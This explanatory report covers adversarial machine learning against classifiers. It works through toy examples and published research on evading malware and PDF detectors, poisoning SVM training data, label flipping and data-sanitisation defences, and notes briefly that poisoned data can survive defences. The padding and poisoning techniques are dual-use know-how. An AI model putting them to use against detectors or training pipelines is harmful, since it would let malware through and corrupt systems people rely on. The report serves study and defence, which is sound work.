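# Evasion and poisoning attacks on machine-learning classifiers, and what they mean for military AI

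## Classifiers and the two ways to attack them

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign an input to one of several classes. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, antivirus firms use them to tell malicious software (malware) from harmless software, and military developers use them to tell tanks from trucks in images. In each of these settings, somebody gains from a wrong answer and has two broad ways to cause one. They can change an input after training so that the classifier gets it wrong, which is called an evasion attack, or change the training data so that the trained classifier makes mistakes, which is called a poisoning attack. Researchers call the study of such attacks, and of defences against them, adversarial machine learning.

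### How a classifier learns

A toy malware detector describes every program by two features. A feature is a measured property of an input, expressed as a number. The feature x₁ counts the program's instructions that overwrite other files, and x₂ counts those that draw windows and menus, so each program can be plotted as a point (x₁, x₂) on graph paper. The developer collects four programs and labels the malicious ones, at (6, 2) and (8, 4), y = +1 and the harmless ones, at (2, 6) and (4, 8), y = −1.

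The detector computes a score f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and calls a program malicious if the score is positive and harmless if it is negative. To train the detector, the developer picks a loss function, which measures how large each mistake is. A common one is the squared error (f(x) − y)², where y is the program's label. The training algorithm then looks for the values of w₁, w₂ and b that minimize the total loss over the examples. For these four programs, training gives f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)/4, which reproduces every label exactly and so has a loss of zero.

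The decision boundary is the surface at which the classifier's answer changes, in this case the line f(x) = 0, or x₁ = x₂. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. All four programs lie 4/√2, or about 2.8, from the line, so that is the margin.

A low training loss does not by itself show that a classifier will work on new examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a lookup table storing each training example with its label fits the training data perfectly but fails on anything new. A straight line generalises better but may be too simple for complex data. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and measure the test accuracy, which is the share of those examples that the finished classifier gets right.

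### Evasion and poisoning on the example

A malware author's program is at (6, 3). Its score is +0.75, so the detector catches it. The author can't remove the file-overwriting instructions without defeating the program's purpose, but can add window-drawing instructions that never run. Adding four of them moves the program to (6, 7) and lowers its score to −0.25, so the detector passes it, although the program does exactly what it did before. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

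The author could also leave the program unchanged and attack the training data. Suppose one extra program, at (9, 1), is added to the data with the label "harmless". The old rule gives it a score of +2, but the label's value is −1, so the squared error is 9. The training algorithm changes the rule to reduce that error, and the new best fit is f(x) = (x₁ − x₂ − 4)/12.

| Program | Position | Score before poisoning | Score after poisoning |
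|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious training examples | (6, 2) and (8, 4) | +1 | 0 |
| Harmless training examples | (2, 6) and (4, 8) | −1 | −0.67 |
| The author's malware, unpadded | (6, 3) | +0.75 | −0.08 |
| The planted example | (9, 1) | +2 | +0.33 |

The author's malware now passes without any padding. The planted example itself still scores as malicious, but it was planted only to move the boundary. One example in five is far more of the training data than an attacker could expect to control in a real system.

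Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that poisoning is hard to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. Most of the cases they list involve systems that keep learning from what strangers send them. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam classifier. Someone also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects and analyses suspicious files, to get that family misclassified.

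Poisoning comes in two kinds with different purposes. Availability poisoning lowers a classifier's overall accuracy until the classifier is useless. In the toy detector, a program planted at (1, 9) with the label "malicious" pushes the boundary the other way, and the detector flags a harmless program at (3, 6). If there are enough false alarms, users switch the detector off. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters this way in 2008, by getting the filter to train on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail.

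Targeted poisoning changes how a classifier labels a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. A straight line is too inflexible for this, because moving it for one program moves it for many. A detector that gives each new program the label of its nearest training example is more flexible. Planting a single example at (6, 3), labelled harmless, makes this detector label the author's malware harmless too, while the malicious programs at (6, 2) and (8, 4) keep their correct labels. The developer's routine checks will usually expose availability poisoning, because accuracy drops, but they are unlikely to catch targeted poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call "notoriously challenging to defend against". A backdoor is a related attack in which the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker.

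### The threat model

Whether any of these attacks is a real danger depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) develops this idea into a scheme with three headings, goal, knowledge and capability, which most later work follows.

An attacker may want to get a malicious input through (an integrity violation), make the system unusable for its legitimate users (an availability violation), or extract private information about the system or its data (a privacy violation, which is outside the scope of this report). The attacker may care about one particular file or accept any. When there are more than two classes, it also matters whether the attacker needs a specific wrong answer. Getting a classifier to label a tank as a truck is harder than getting it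 to give any answer except "tank". Published attack success rates depend heavily on this choice, because they measure the share of attempts in which the classifier errs as the attacker intended.

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. In the toy case, this attacker can see from the formula that each window instruction lowers the score by a quarter, so three bring the malware to the boundary and a fourth takes it across. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs and would have to submit padded copies of the malware until the output changes. This is slower, but often not by much. If the attacker knows that the boundary is a straight line, two points on it are enough to work out the whole rule. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against much larger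 models.

An attacker who cannot query the target, or who fears that repeated queries will draw attention, can collect similar programs and train a surrogate model on them. The attacker knows all of the surrogate's weights and can use them to work out an evasion, which must then also work against the real detector. Researchers call this transfer, and it succeeds often enough that keeping a model secret is weak protection.

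Black-box attackers still need some knowledge of the classifier, and Biggio and Roli (2017) object in *Wild Patterns* to claims that they need none. For example, some detectors run a program and watch its behaviour, so padding the code with instructions that never execute has no effect on them. The attacker must at least know what kind of feature the detector measures. Few real attackers know as much as the white-box setting assumes. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) assumes that the attacker has the training data, which it describes as generally unrealistic but justifies as a worst-case analysis.

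There is little evidence about what attackers do outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples about which the detector was uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than by using the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories also doubt that attacks computed from a model's gradients are the practical route. They think an intruder who already has access to the computer system will often find it easier to tamper with the AI component directly.

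The last heading is capability. For evasion, it covers which features the attacker can change, in which direction and how far. The malware author can raise x₂ freely but cannot lower x₁ without breaking the malware. Tests usually set a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the attacker is allowed. For poisoning, capability covers how many training examples the attacker controls and whether the attacker also controls their labels. The planted program at (9, 1) needed a false label. Where an antivirus company assigns the labels itself, an outsider can submit files but cannot choose their labels, which makes the attack harder. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning without control over the labels clean-label poisoning.

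### Why test accuracy says little about security

Test accuracy is a reliable estimate of future performance only if future inputs come from the same source as the test examples. Barreno and colleagues call this assumption stationarity. Standard refinements of testing also depend on it. Cross-validation, for instance, splits the collected data into training and test portions several times, but Biggio and colleagues point out that every portion still comes from the same collection.

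The assumption can fail without any attacker. Software changes from year to year, so a detector trained on old programs is soon used on new ones. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An attacker makes the problem worse by deliberately choosing inputs that cause errors. If a detector classifies 99 percent of ordinary programs correctly, an attacker only needs to find a program in the remaining one percent, or make one that the test set didn't contain.

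Suppose the test set for the toy detector includes five malicious programs, in which file-overwriting instructions outnumber window instructions by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The detector catches all five when they are unmodified, so its ordinary test accuracy on them is 100 percent. If an attacker can add up to four window instructions to each program, two get through, an attack success rate of 40 percent. The robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs still classified correctly when each is attacked within the stated budget, is then 60 percent. With a budget of eight instructions, it falls to 20 percent.

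Choosing the more accurate of two classifiers can be a mistake. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with a hypothetical pair in which the classifier that is more accurate on clean data loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger. In the toy case, a cruder detector might ignore x₂ and flag any program with five or more file-overwriting instructions. It would wrongly flag a backup tool at (7, 12), which the two-feature detector passes, but padding a program with window instructions would not change the result.

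Biggio and colleagues propose a what-if analysis, in which a classifier's designer states a threat model, simulates the attacks that follow from it and measures the damage before deployment. This is better than waiting for real attacks, but Barreno and colleagues had already noticed that testing against one type of attack encourages adversaries to invent types that the test left out. Robust accuracy therefore measures how well a classifier withstands only the attacks used in the test.

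### From spam filters to a common taxonomy

Kearns and Li did the earliest theoretical work on the problem in 1988, when they studied learning from examples that an adversary had partly corrupted. According to a summary by Barreno and colleagues, they proved that a learner can in general keep its error rate below ε only if the corrupted fraction of its training data is smaller than ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 1 percent, that means slightly less than 1 percent of the examples.

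Practical attacks began with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail, the same idea as the window-drawing trick. Also in 2004, John Graham-Cumming described training a second spam filter on the responses of the first and using it to find words that would get spam through. The second filter was an early surrogate model. Biggio and Roli recount how spammers moved their text into attached images in 2005 and, once filters could read text in images, covered the images with noise. Biggio and Roli tell this history partly to correct a common belief that the field began around 2014, when work on imperceptibly altered photographs drew wide attention to it.

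In 2006, Barreno and colleagues moved from these separate tricks to the general question of whether machine learning can be secure. They classified attacks by whether the attack influences training, how specific its target is, and whether it lets intrusions through or makes the system unusable. They also worked out in full one poisoning attack, against a detector that accepts anything within a fixed radius of the average of its training data and then retrains on whatever it has accepted. The attacker keeps submitting points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side of the intended intrusion, and the average gradually moves towards it. If the detector starts with N honest examples and the attacker supplies all later ones, moving the average by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) points. That is about 1.7 planted points per honest example for one radius, and about 19 for three. The detector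 is deliberately naive, but the calculation showed that the effort an attack requires can be quantified.

NIST's taxonomy is the current attempt at a shared vocabulary. Its 2025 edition treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. Within each group it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, and further by the stage of learning and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. Each type of attack has an identifying number. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) of the Japan AI Safety Institute complain in *Securing AI Systems* that the categories overlap, so that model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself, appears under three numbers. The criticism is fair, but the overlap does little harm for classifiers, because evasion and poisoning are still clearly separate categories.

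Vassilev and colleagues offer little encouragement on the question from 2006. Some cryptographic systems have been mathematically proved secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and most defences have been accepted because they appear to work in practice.

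## Poisoning a support vector machine

Much of the research on availability poisoning, which lowers a classifier's overall accuracy, builds on a 2012 attack against the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM is a classifier whose decision boundary depends on only a few of its training examples, so an attacker may be able to move the whole boundary by adding one example in the right place.

### The widest margin

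If one straight line can separate two classes, many can, and SVM training selects the one with the largest margin. For the four programs of the toy malware detector, this is x₁ = x₂, the same line that the squared-error method produced. Every example contributes to the squared error, but examples well clear of the boundary on the correct side have no effect on an SVM.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, write the training problem as minimising

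½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), with f(x) = w·x + b.

Here w is the list of weights, ‖w‖ is its length, and yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1) of training example xᵢ. The margin equals 1/‖w‖, so the first term favours a wide margin. The second term adds up the hinge loss, which is zero for an example with yᵢf(xᵢ) of at least 1 and grows linearly as the example moves into the margin and across the boundary. The constant C sets how heavily these violations are penalised. A hard-margin SVM allows no violations, while a soft-margin SVM allows some in exchange for a wider margin. Real data usually require a soft margin. For example, no straight line can separate the toy detector's programs once the attacker has planted one at (9, 1).

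Training also gives each example a number αᵢ between 0 and C, and the same rule can take the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

The kernel K measures how similar two examples are. The boundary is straight if the kernel is the dot product xᵢ·x, but it can curve around groups of examples if the kernel falls off with distance, as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel does.

Many of the αᵢ are zero. Their examples, called reserve points, drop out of the sum, and a developer could delete them and retrain without changing the boundary. The remaining examples are the support vectors. Some lie on the edge of the margin. The others lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and their αᵢ equal the maximum, C.

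### One false label on a number line

Suppose each example has a single feature. Two negative examples lie at −2 and −1, and two positive ones at 1 and 2. The hard-margin boundary is halfway between the closest opposing examples, −1 and 1, so it is at 0. Moving the outer two examples to −200 and 200 would not change the boundary.

An attacker now adds one example at 0.5 with the label "negative". The closest opposing examples are then at 0.5 and 1, so the boundary moves to 0.75. Adding a thousand clean examples beyond −1 and 1 would not reduce the shift. If the boundary were instead set midway between the two class averages, it would move only to 0.33, and hardly at all with a thousand more clean examples.

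The damage depends on where future inputs fall. If the two classes follow normal distributions with means −1.5 and 1.5 and variance 0.6, the original boundary misclassifies 2.6 percent of each class. The shifted boundary misclassifies 16.7 percent of the positives and 0.2 percent of the negatives, which raises the average error to 8.4 percent.

A soft-margin SVM is somewhat more resistant. With C = 1, training allows a loss on the planted example and the boundary stops at 0.5, giving an average error of 5.2 percent. When C is 8 or more, the result is the same as for the hard margin. C limits the α of any single example, but with a straight boundary, an example's contribution to the weights is α times its position, so an attacker who can place an example far enough away can still do great damage.

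### Searching for the worst position

In two dimensions, or in the 784 dimensions of a small image, the most damaging position is no longer obvious. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed how to search for it in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Their attacker fixes the planted example's label y_c and varies its position x_c. The attacker also draws a validation set, a second sample of correctly labelled examples, and uses it to measure the damage:

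L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖf(xₖ)).

The sum runs over the validation examples, and f is the rule the SVM learns when x_c is in its training data. The attacker wants the x_c that makes L largest. L is a hinge loss instead of an error count because an error count stays flat and then jumps as x_c moves, so the attacker couldn't use its slope to decide where to move x_c next.

Retraining the SVM for every possible position of x_c would take far too long, so the attacker uses gradient ascent, repeatedly moving x_c a small step in the direction in which L rises fastest. L depends on x_c only through the trained SVM, so to find that direction the attacker has to predict how the trained SVM will change when x_c moves slightly.

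The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem, make this prediction possible. For an SVM, let gᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ) − 1. Then gᵢ is positive for reserve points, zero for support vectors on the edge of the margin, and negative for support vectors that violate the margin. The conditions also require that Σⱼ αⱼyⱼ = 0. If the planted example moves very slightly and no example changes group, this sum must remain zero, and so must gᵢ for every support vector on the edge. This gives exactly enough linear equations to find the changes in those support vectors' α values and in b.

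On the number line, for example, as long as the planted example at t and the clean one at 1 remain on the edges of the margin, f(t) = −1 and f(1) = 1, which puts the boundary at (t + 1)/2. An attacker can therefore calculate, without retraining the classifier, that moving the planted example from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the boundary from 0.75 to 0.8.

The general solution gives the gradient

∂L/∂u = −α_c Σₖ [Mₖ ∂Q_sc/∂u + ∂Q_kc/∂u],

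Mₖ = −(1/ζ)[Q_ks(ζQ_ss⁻¹ − vvᵀ) + yₖvᵀ].

The sum covers only validation examples with loss above zero. The published formula lacks the first minus sign, but L adds up values of −gₖ, so an attacker needs the sign to increase L.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | The direction in which the planted example moves; ∂/∂u is the rate of change along it |
| c, k, s | Subscripts for the planted example, a validation example, and the support vectors on the edge of the margin |
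| α_c | The planted example's α in the trained SVM |
| Q | Kernel values multiplied by both labels, so that Q_kc = yₖy_cK(xₖ, x_c); Q_ss, Q_ks and Q_sc are the tables of such values for the groups in their subscripts |
| y_s | The labels of the support vectors on the edge of the margin |
| v, ζ | Shorthand for Q_ss⁻¹y_s and y_sᵀQ_ss⁻¹y_s |

Inside the brackets, ∂Q_kc/∂u is the direct effect of the planted example on a validation example. The term with Mₖ is the indirect effect, through the readjustment of the other support vectors and b. Both are multiplied by α_c, so if the planted example becomes a reserve point, where α_c is zero, the gradient is also zero and the search stops.

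The attacker first copies a genuine example from the class under attack and flips its label. The attacker trains the SVM with this copy included, then repeatedly computes the gradient, moves the copy a small fixed distance and updates the SVM until L barely improves. The steps have to be small because the formula holds only while no example changes group. Like any hill-climbing method, the search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. With a straight boundary, the damage keeps growing as the planted example moves away, so the attacker has to limit how far it can go.

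*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* first tests the method on artificial data with two features and 25 training examples per class. The first feature is drawn from normal distributions with the same means and variance as in the number-line example, and the second carries no information. With a linear kernel, the planted example moves to a corner of the permitted square. With an RBF kernel, it stops inside the square, at a point which is also the position with the highest classification error.

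### One image among a hundred

The main test used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each pixel's brightness is one feature. The researchers trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images, the attacker had 500 validation images, and the test set held about 2,000 images of each digit.

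In the runs the paper shows, one planted image raised the error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. During the search, the foot of a 7 labelled "1" straightened, making the digit look more like a 1, and the lower part of a 9 labelled "8" became rounder.

These runs also allow a comparison with a random label flip, because the search starts from a randomly chosen image with a false label. The error at the first step is what an attacker would get from the false label alone, and the later rise comes from altering the image's pixels.

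One image in 101 is about 1 percent of the training data. At that level of corruption, the limit that Kearns and Li proved in 1988 rules out only error rates below about 1 percent. It doesn't make a loss of ten points or more unavoidable, so the damage comes from how this SVM was trained on this small sample.

The paper presents the individual runs as illustrations. The researchers also repeated the attack on randomly drawn training sets, planting several images one after another. The average error rose steadily with the share of poisoned images, but results varied widely between runs, which the researchers attributed to the small samples.

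### What the attacker needs

The attacker in these experiments has the exact training data. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead, but they did not test how much of the effect would remain.

Control over the label is a more serious requirement, and the paper calls it an important practical limitation. If people check the labels, the planted example has to deceive them too. The blurring of a 7 towards a 1 might help, but nobody asked human labellers to judge the images.

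The attacker also needs a real object that has the computed features. For scanned digits this is easy, because the features are the pixels. For spam, the attacker would have to write an email whose word counts match the search result, a problem the paper leaves open.

The attacker then has to get the planted example into the training data. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the exposed systems include classifiers that learn continuously and classifiers that developers retrain on data collected in use, especially with little or no human labelling.

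The size of the training set is probably the most important caveat to the jump in error from 2–5 to 15–20 percent. A hundred images with 784 features each leave the boundary poorly determined, so one more image can shift it a long way. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticise evaluations on heavily reduced versions of the 1-versus-7 task for this reason, among others. When they tested stronger, more recent attacks on a linear SVM with 3 percent poison, the error on 1 versus 7 rose from 1.2 to 3.6 percent. Three times the share of poison did much less harm, so the larger jump should not be taken as typical of SVMs trained on plenty of data.

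### Changing only the labels

An insider, or a user whose feedback serves as training data, may be able to change labels but not add or alter examples. Xiao and colleagues give the case of an attacker who opens an account with a collaborative spam filter and mislabels messages. They also mention an online detector of malicious PDF files that prompts users to confirm its classifications.

The attacker may flip a fixed number of labels and wants the set of flips that does the most damage. Trying every set is infeasible, since 20 labels can be chosen from 200 in about 10²⁷ ways. The researchers therefore devised several shortcuts. One looks for the flips that rotate the boundary through the largest angle, and another builds groups of flips that are harmful in combination.

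The label-flipping attacks were tested on five public datasets, with 500 training examples from each. When the attacker flipped 20 percent of the labels, the classifier's error came close to 50 percent, the rate expected from random guessing. Simple strategies, including random flips, hardly reached 30 percent. The attacker again knew all the training data.

Curved boundaries did not protect SVMs from label flipping. On artificial data whose classes a curve could separate, flipping 10 percent of the labels raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5 to 21.75 percent. A flexible boundary may even be easier to distort than a straight one. Earlier theory had suggested that a kernel with a limited range, such as the RBF kernel, would restrict the influence of any planted example, but that argument applies to attackers who move examples to extreme positions, not to those who change labels.

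Random flips do much less damage when there are more data. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained a linear SVM on 8,000 MNIST images to recognise all ten digits. With 20 percent of the labels wrong, its accuracy fell from 84.0 to 79.05 percent. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. These figures are a fair guide to the damage from careless labelling, but they are of little use for estimating the damage from an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, as the gap in Xiao and colleagues' results shows.

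### Filtering the training data

The usual defence is data sanitisation, in which the developer deletes suspicious examples before training. *Curie* (2016) was an early proposal for filtering out planted examples before retraining an SVM.

On the number line, the developer could delete every example that lies more than 1 away from the average of its class. The honest negatives average −1.5, so this filter removes the planted example at 0.5. The most damaging negative example that could pass the filter is at −0.5. It moves the boundary to 0.25 and raises the average error to 3.3 percent, instead of 8.4 percent.

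A filter that stops all known attacks may still fail against the next one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated a ceiling on the damage from any attack that passes a given filter. Take any fixed classifier θ, and let ε be the number of planted examples per honest one. However the attacker chooses the planted examples, the total loss of θ per honest example is at most

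U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the honest data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example the filter allows).

Training minimizes total loss, so the poisoned classifier's total loss cannot be higher than that of θ. Its loss on the honest data alone is no higher than its total, so θ's total loss is an upper bound on that as well. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the same bound applies to the error rate on the honest data.

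To find the θ with the lowest U, the researchers' algorithm alternates between finding the most harmful example that the filter allows and adjusting θ to it. The lowest U it finds is the ceiling, and the harmful examples it has collected form an actual attack. If the damage from this attack is close to the ceiling, no other attack can do much more.

The ceiling holds only if the honest training data closely resemble the test data and the filter does not delete honest examples that matter for the boundary. The calculation also needs clean data, so it can help a developer compare filters at the design stage but cannot guarantee the safety of a system in use.

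Steinhardt and colleagues combined two filters that delete examples too far from their class average. The sphere filter measures distance in every direction, while the slab filter measures it only along the line that joins the two class averages. At first the researchers gave the filters the true averages, which a real developer would not have. On 1 versus 7, now with all 13,007 training images, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4 percent, even with 30 planted examples for every 100 honest ones. The certified ceiling was 7 percent. The classifier was nearly as resistant on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, with a ceiling of 10 percent. But when it had to sort IMDB film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, 3 percent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 percent despite the filters.

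A real developer has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poison. On the number line, two copies of the planted example at 0.5 pull the average of the negatives from −1.5 to −0.5. Both copies are now within the permitted distance of 1, so the filter keeps them and deletes the honest example at −2 instead. The boundary moves to 0.75, just as it would without a filter. Steinhardt and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested filters on real data. When the filter used averages from the poisoned data, 30 percent poison raised the error in telling 1s from 7s to 40 percent, though the task remained safe with up to 5 percent poison.

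A year later, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same three researchers (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tried to defeat filters with small amounts of poison. They tested the sphere and slab filters and three others. One of these deletes examples with a high training loss, another deletes those far from their nearest neighbours, and the third deletes those that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5 percent of each class.

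Their attacks place all the planted examples at a few positions. For an SVM with two classes, they prove that two distinct positions are enough for a full-strength attack. This concentration defeats the neighbour filter, because every planted example has copies of itself as neighbours. If concentration alone does not defeat a filter, the attacker searches only among positions that the filter would accept. One version of the attack first picks a bad classifier that still fits the training data well, then computes planted examples that would lead training to that classifier.

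Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email from 3 to 24 percent, whichever of the filters the developer used. On the IMDB reviews, the error rose from 12 to 29 percent. The older gradient attack, adapted to stay within the filters' limits, could not raise the Enron error above 10 percent. Even the improved version of the gradient attack had almost no effect on the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart.

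Koh and colleagues also warn against defending the classifier by penalising large weights more heavily, which has the same effect as lowering C. This limits the influence of each example, but it can make poisoning more effective because the classifier is then less able to fit the few planted examples.

The attacker has large advantages, including knowledge of the training data, the training procedure and even the test set. The defences are also automatic, and a person reading the planted emails might well notice something odd, although human inspection is unlikely to be practical for very large collections.

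Data sanitisation still fails against some attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned data that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. The paper recommends examining the trained model as well as the data. Its attack works differently from the SVM attacks, so the result is evidence about sanitisation in general, not about these particular filters. *SAGE* (2026) proposes cleaning a training set by comparing it with verified examples. The 2017 results suggest why this could help, since the filters worked far better with class averages that the attacker could not influence.

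### Why some data resist

Results in these experiments varied more between datasets than between attacks. Suya and colleagues ran the best available attacks on several datasets, with no filter in place, and found that most did about equally well on a given dataset. The table shows the largest increase in a linear SVM's error with 3 percent poison.

| Dataset | Error before | Increase in error | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
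|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 versus 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 4 versus 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron email | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns are based on the scores the unpoisoned SVM gives the data. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is how much scores vary within a class. The permitted range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores a valid planted example could get. Poisoning does little when the classes are compact and far apart and the permitted range is small. The digit data meet these conditions because pixel values have fixed limits and a 1 looks quite unlike a 7. Emails, by contrast, can contain any of thousands of words, most of which are of little use in identifying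 spam, and an attacker can combine them freely.

A classifier with a low error rate before an attack can still be vulnerable to poisoning. When the researchers removed the Enron emails closest to the boundary, the SVM's initial error fell to 0.2 percent, but poisoning still raised it by 33.1 percentage points.

For one simple case, they worked out the best possible attack exactly. The data have one feature and follow two normal distributions with equal spread, the training set is very large, and the classifier can move its boundary or swap its two sides but cannot change the size of its weight. The best attack puts all its examples at the two ends of the permitted range with the wrong labels. If the range is wide enough, this reverses the classifier, which then gets nearly everything wrong. Otherwise it shifts the boundary by some distance s. For the classes in the number-line example, the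 error is then

½Φ((s − 1.5)/σ) + ½Φ((−s − 1.5)/σ),

where σ = √0.6 and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A shift of 0.75 gives 8.4 percent, as before. But if planted examples must lie between −4 and 4, 3 percent poison can shift the boundary by only about 0.07, and the error rises from 2.64 to 2.69 percent. To reverse the classifier, the attacker would need examples nearly 80 units from zero. The number-line SVM was fragile because it had four training examples and a hard margin, and the same two classes are very hard to poison when data are plentiful.

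For real datasets, Suya and colleagues show a correlation and offer a plausible mechanism, but they don't claim to have proved that separation, spread and range cause the differences. Their explanation fits the results of filtering. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters together narrowed the attacker's range considerably, yet poisoning still raised the error from 3.2 to 28.8 percent. A developer therefore can't infer from tests on digits how well a classifier of emails or vehicles would withstand poisoning.

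### Single targets

Linear classifiers are also open to targeted poisoning. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few training labels an attacker would have to change to get one chosen input misclassified. They assume the attacker knows only that the classifier is linear. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, they found that changing two training labels could make the classifier label one 0 as a 4.

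Finding the smallest number of changes is an NP-complete problem, so probably no method is fast in every case. The researchers compute a lower and an upper limit instead. For the lower limit, they divide the training data into small parts, find the smallest number of changes for each part separately, and add these up. Changes that work for the whole dataset must also work within every part, so the total cannot exceed the true minimum. Across 15 public datasets, the changes needed averaged as little as 3 percent of the labels in some cases.

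Their definition is cautious from the defender's point of view because it requires only that some linear classifier fit all the altered labels and give the attacker's answer. A particular training algorithm might produce a different classifier, so changing two labels makes the error possible but not certain. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe a related danger, in which mislabelled examples of a class the developer never considered could cause a classifier to accept a "foe" as a "friend".

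## Evading detectors of malicious PDF files and Android apps

Poisoning requires the ability to change the training data, but malware authors can always alter their own files until a detector classifies them as benign. Researchers have studied this kind of evasion most closely on static detectors, which classify a file from its contents without running it. Running every file in a test environment would show what it does, but that takes too much time and computing power for most uses.

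### From a file to a score

A PDF file is a tree of linked objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts. Keywords mark the type of each object, so a simple detector can use the count of each keyword as a feature. An Android app contains a manifest and compiled code. The manifest lists the app's components and the permissions it requests, and a detector can search the code for network addresses and calls to sensitive system functions.

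DREBIN, which Daniel Arp and colleagues introduced in 2014, is the standard research detector for Android malware. It represents an app as a list of features, each recorded as 1 if the app has it and 0 if not. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports 1,461,078 different features in a training set of 75,000 apps. DREBIN gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features an app has, and classifies the app as malicious if the sum exceeds a threshold (*When the Guard failed the Droid*, 2020).

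A toy version with five items and a threshold of zero shows the weakness of such a sum. The malware in the table secretly texts premium-rate numbers.

| Item | Weight | Original malware | Padded malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | +2 | yes | yes |
| Reads the contact list | +1 | no | no |
| Has a settings screen | −1.5 | no | yes |
| Has an invite-a-friend screen | −1 | no | no |
| Shows a map | −0.75 | no | yes |
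| **Score** | | **+2** | **−0.25** |

As with the window-drawing instructions in the earlier example, harmless additions reverse the verdict without changing what the malware does.

Moving the boundary would not solve this, because a genuine messaging app with a settings screen and a map has the same five features as the padded malware. Any rule based on these features must flag both or pass both.

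### Gradient descent with additions only

With a linear score, adding an item always has the same effect. With a curved boundary, the effect depends on what else is in the file, so the attacker needs a way to choose the next change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, describe a general method that they first presented in 2013. It uses gradient descent, the same step-by-step search as in the SVM poisoning attack, but aimed at lowering the detector's score. For a malicious PDF with keyword counts x⁰, the attacker looks for new counts x that minimise

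g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰.

Here g(x) is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look more malicious. d(x, x⁰) is the number of added keywords, and d_max is the perturbation budget. The condition x ≥ x⁰ means that no keyword count may decrease. The researchers included it because removing an object from a PDF can easily corrupt the file, while adding one is simple.

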